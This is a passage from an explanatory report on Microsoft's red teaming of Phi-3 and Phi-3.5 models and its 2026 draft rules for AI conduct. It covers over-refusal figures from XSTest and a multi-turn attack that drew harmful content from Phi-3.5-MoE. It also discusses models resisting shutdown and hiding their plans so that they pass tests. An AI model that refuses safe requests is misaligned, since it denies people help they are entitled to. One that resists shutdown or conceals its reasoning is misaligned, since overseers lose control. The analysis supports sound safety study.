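Phi-3-small refused 30 more unsafe prompts than Llama-3, but also 60 more safe ones. On this test, its extra caution does more good than harm only if answering an unsafe prompt is more than twice as bad as refusing a safe one.

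The balance changes when unsafe requests are rare, just as it did for fraudulent logins. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and the two models keep the same refusal rates. Phi-3-small would then refuse 15 more unsafe requests than Llama-3 and 2,376 more safe ones, so an unsafe answer would have to be about 158 times as bad as a needless refusal for Phi-3-small to be the better choice. This overstates the problem for everyday use, because XSTest is designed to detect exaggerated caution. Many of its safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, so they are much more likely to be refused than an ordinary request, such as one for a soup recipe.

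Haider and colleagues are broadly right to describe the results as a trade-off between being helpful and being harmless, but some models did better than others on both counts. Llama-3 refused five more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and 25 fewer safe ones. They call this a slight advantage, although Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama-3. Phi-3-medium also beat Phi-3-mini on both counts. Some of the needless refusals were therefore avoidable, and better training or a more capable model might have prevented them.

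They published these scores only for the finished models, so it is unclear whether the later rounds made the models more selective or simply more inclined to refuse.

### Other languages and longer conversations

In August 2024 Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, which handle more languages. The red team had fluent speakers test one of them, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It usually refused direct requests for harmful content in all four and withstood common attempts to get around its safeguards. It refused slightly more often in English, but the team found no significant difference across languages in how much harmful content it produced. It often replied in English to requests in other languages.

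An automated test of about 2,800 malicious prompts per language gave less even results. Phi-3.5-MoE refused 88% of the prompts in Spanish but only 66% in Chinese. This doesn't necessarily contradict the red team's findings, since a model can respond to a malicious prompt without refusing it or writing anything harmful. Mistral-Nemo, the rival model in the test, also refused less often in Chinese, so the translated prompts or GPT-4's grading may explain part of the gap.

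The more serious failure came in longer conversations. With one approach spread over several messages, the testers got Phi-3.5-MoE to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language they tried, including English. A model that refuses a request in a single message can evidently comply with it over a longer conversation, so refusal rates on single prompts are an incomplete measure of safety.

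The red team did little testing in languages with less training data. Engler had pointed out the same weakness in moderation systems for Urdu and Amharic in her 2023 report.

### Lessons from 100 products

In January 2025 the AI Red Team published a broader account of its work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on more than 80 operations since 2021. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) thank Engler, who is not a co-author, for her feedback.

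They advise starting with the harm that could occur and working backwards to the ways someone might cause it, because the same model is more dangerous in some products than in others. An error in a summary of a patient's medical records, for instance, could do more damage than one in a short story. The product around the model can also have weaknesses. In one operation, the team found that an outdated software component, unrelated to the AI, had left a security hole in a video-processing service. The component was then replaced.

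The model's abilities affect the risk too. While testing Phi-3, the team found that the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to manipulate. A smaller model may not understand an elaborate attack, in which case testing it for that attack wastes time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from running benchmarks such as XSTest. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while red teamers can look for new ones. In one operation, red teamers connected a language model to speech software and showed that the combined system could try to scam someone in a spoken conversation. This proved that the fraud is possible but didn't measure how many people would fall for it.

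The paper also explains why people still have to do some of the testing. A language model can usually detect hate speech in a reply, but it is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity, so the team brought in specialists. The team also tested how chatbots responded to people who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves, and worked with experts in psychology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. Like moderation, this work exposes testers to a lot of disturbing material, and the paper recommends giving them time away from it and mental health support.

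Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when the user, like these distressed users, didn't try to provoke it, and they complain that most safety research concentrates on attackers. Both adversaries in the Phi-3 tests were looking for harmful content, so those tests would have missed many unprovoked failures.

The paper says that no amount of testing can be expected to make a model completely safe. It cites theoretical work that found that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. The aim, borrowed from cybersecurity, is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Break-fix cycles can help, but a repair may create a new weakness. The paper therefore suggests that attackers and defenders might do better to work together continuously. That could find problems sooner, but it would reduce the separation that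 made the Phi-3 red team useful.

Their lessons are practical advice from people who have done a lot of testing. The team chose the case studies, so these illustrate what can go wrong in an AI product better than how often it does.

### Rules for Microsoft's next models

The Phi-3 results are for small models from 2024, and Copilot's current models may behave quite differently. Judging by an undated Microsoft AI job posting, *Member of Technical Staff*, Microsoft still uses post-training to make Copilot safer. The posting seeks someone to develop safety methods for models that handle more than text.

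Microsoft has also widened the range of behaviour it wants to control. Steph Ballard, its director of responsible AI practice, helps set baseline requirements for the teams that build its AI, according to UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Ballard considers risks including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's beliefs.

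In September 2026 Microsoft AI asked for public comment on a draft code of conduct for its own models, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, as Bishop reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026). It runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

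Rules like these need different tests from the ones the red team used on Phi-3. A tester can judge whether a reply contains hate speech by reading it, but to find out whether a model resists shutdown, the tester has to give it a task, let it act and then try to stop it. Such tests are especially relevant to AI agents, the subject of Engler and Dhamani's 2026 talk, because an agent may be able to interfere with the shutdown.

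The rule against hidden reasoning also poses a problem for the break-fix method. If testers find a model writing out a plan to avoid shutdown, the trainers can penalise it. The model may then stop making such plans or merely stop writing them down, and it could pass the next round of tests either way.
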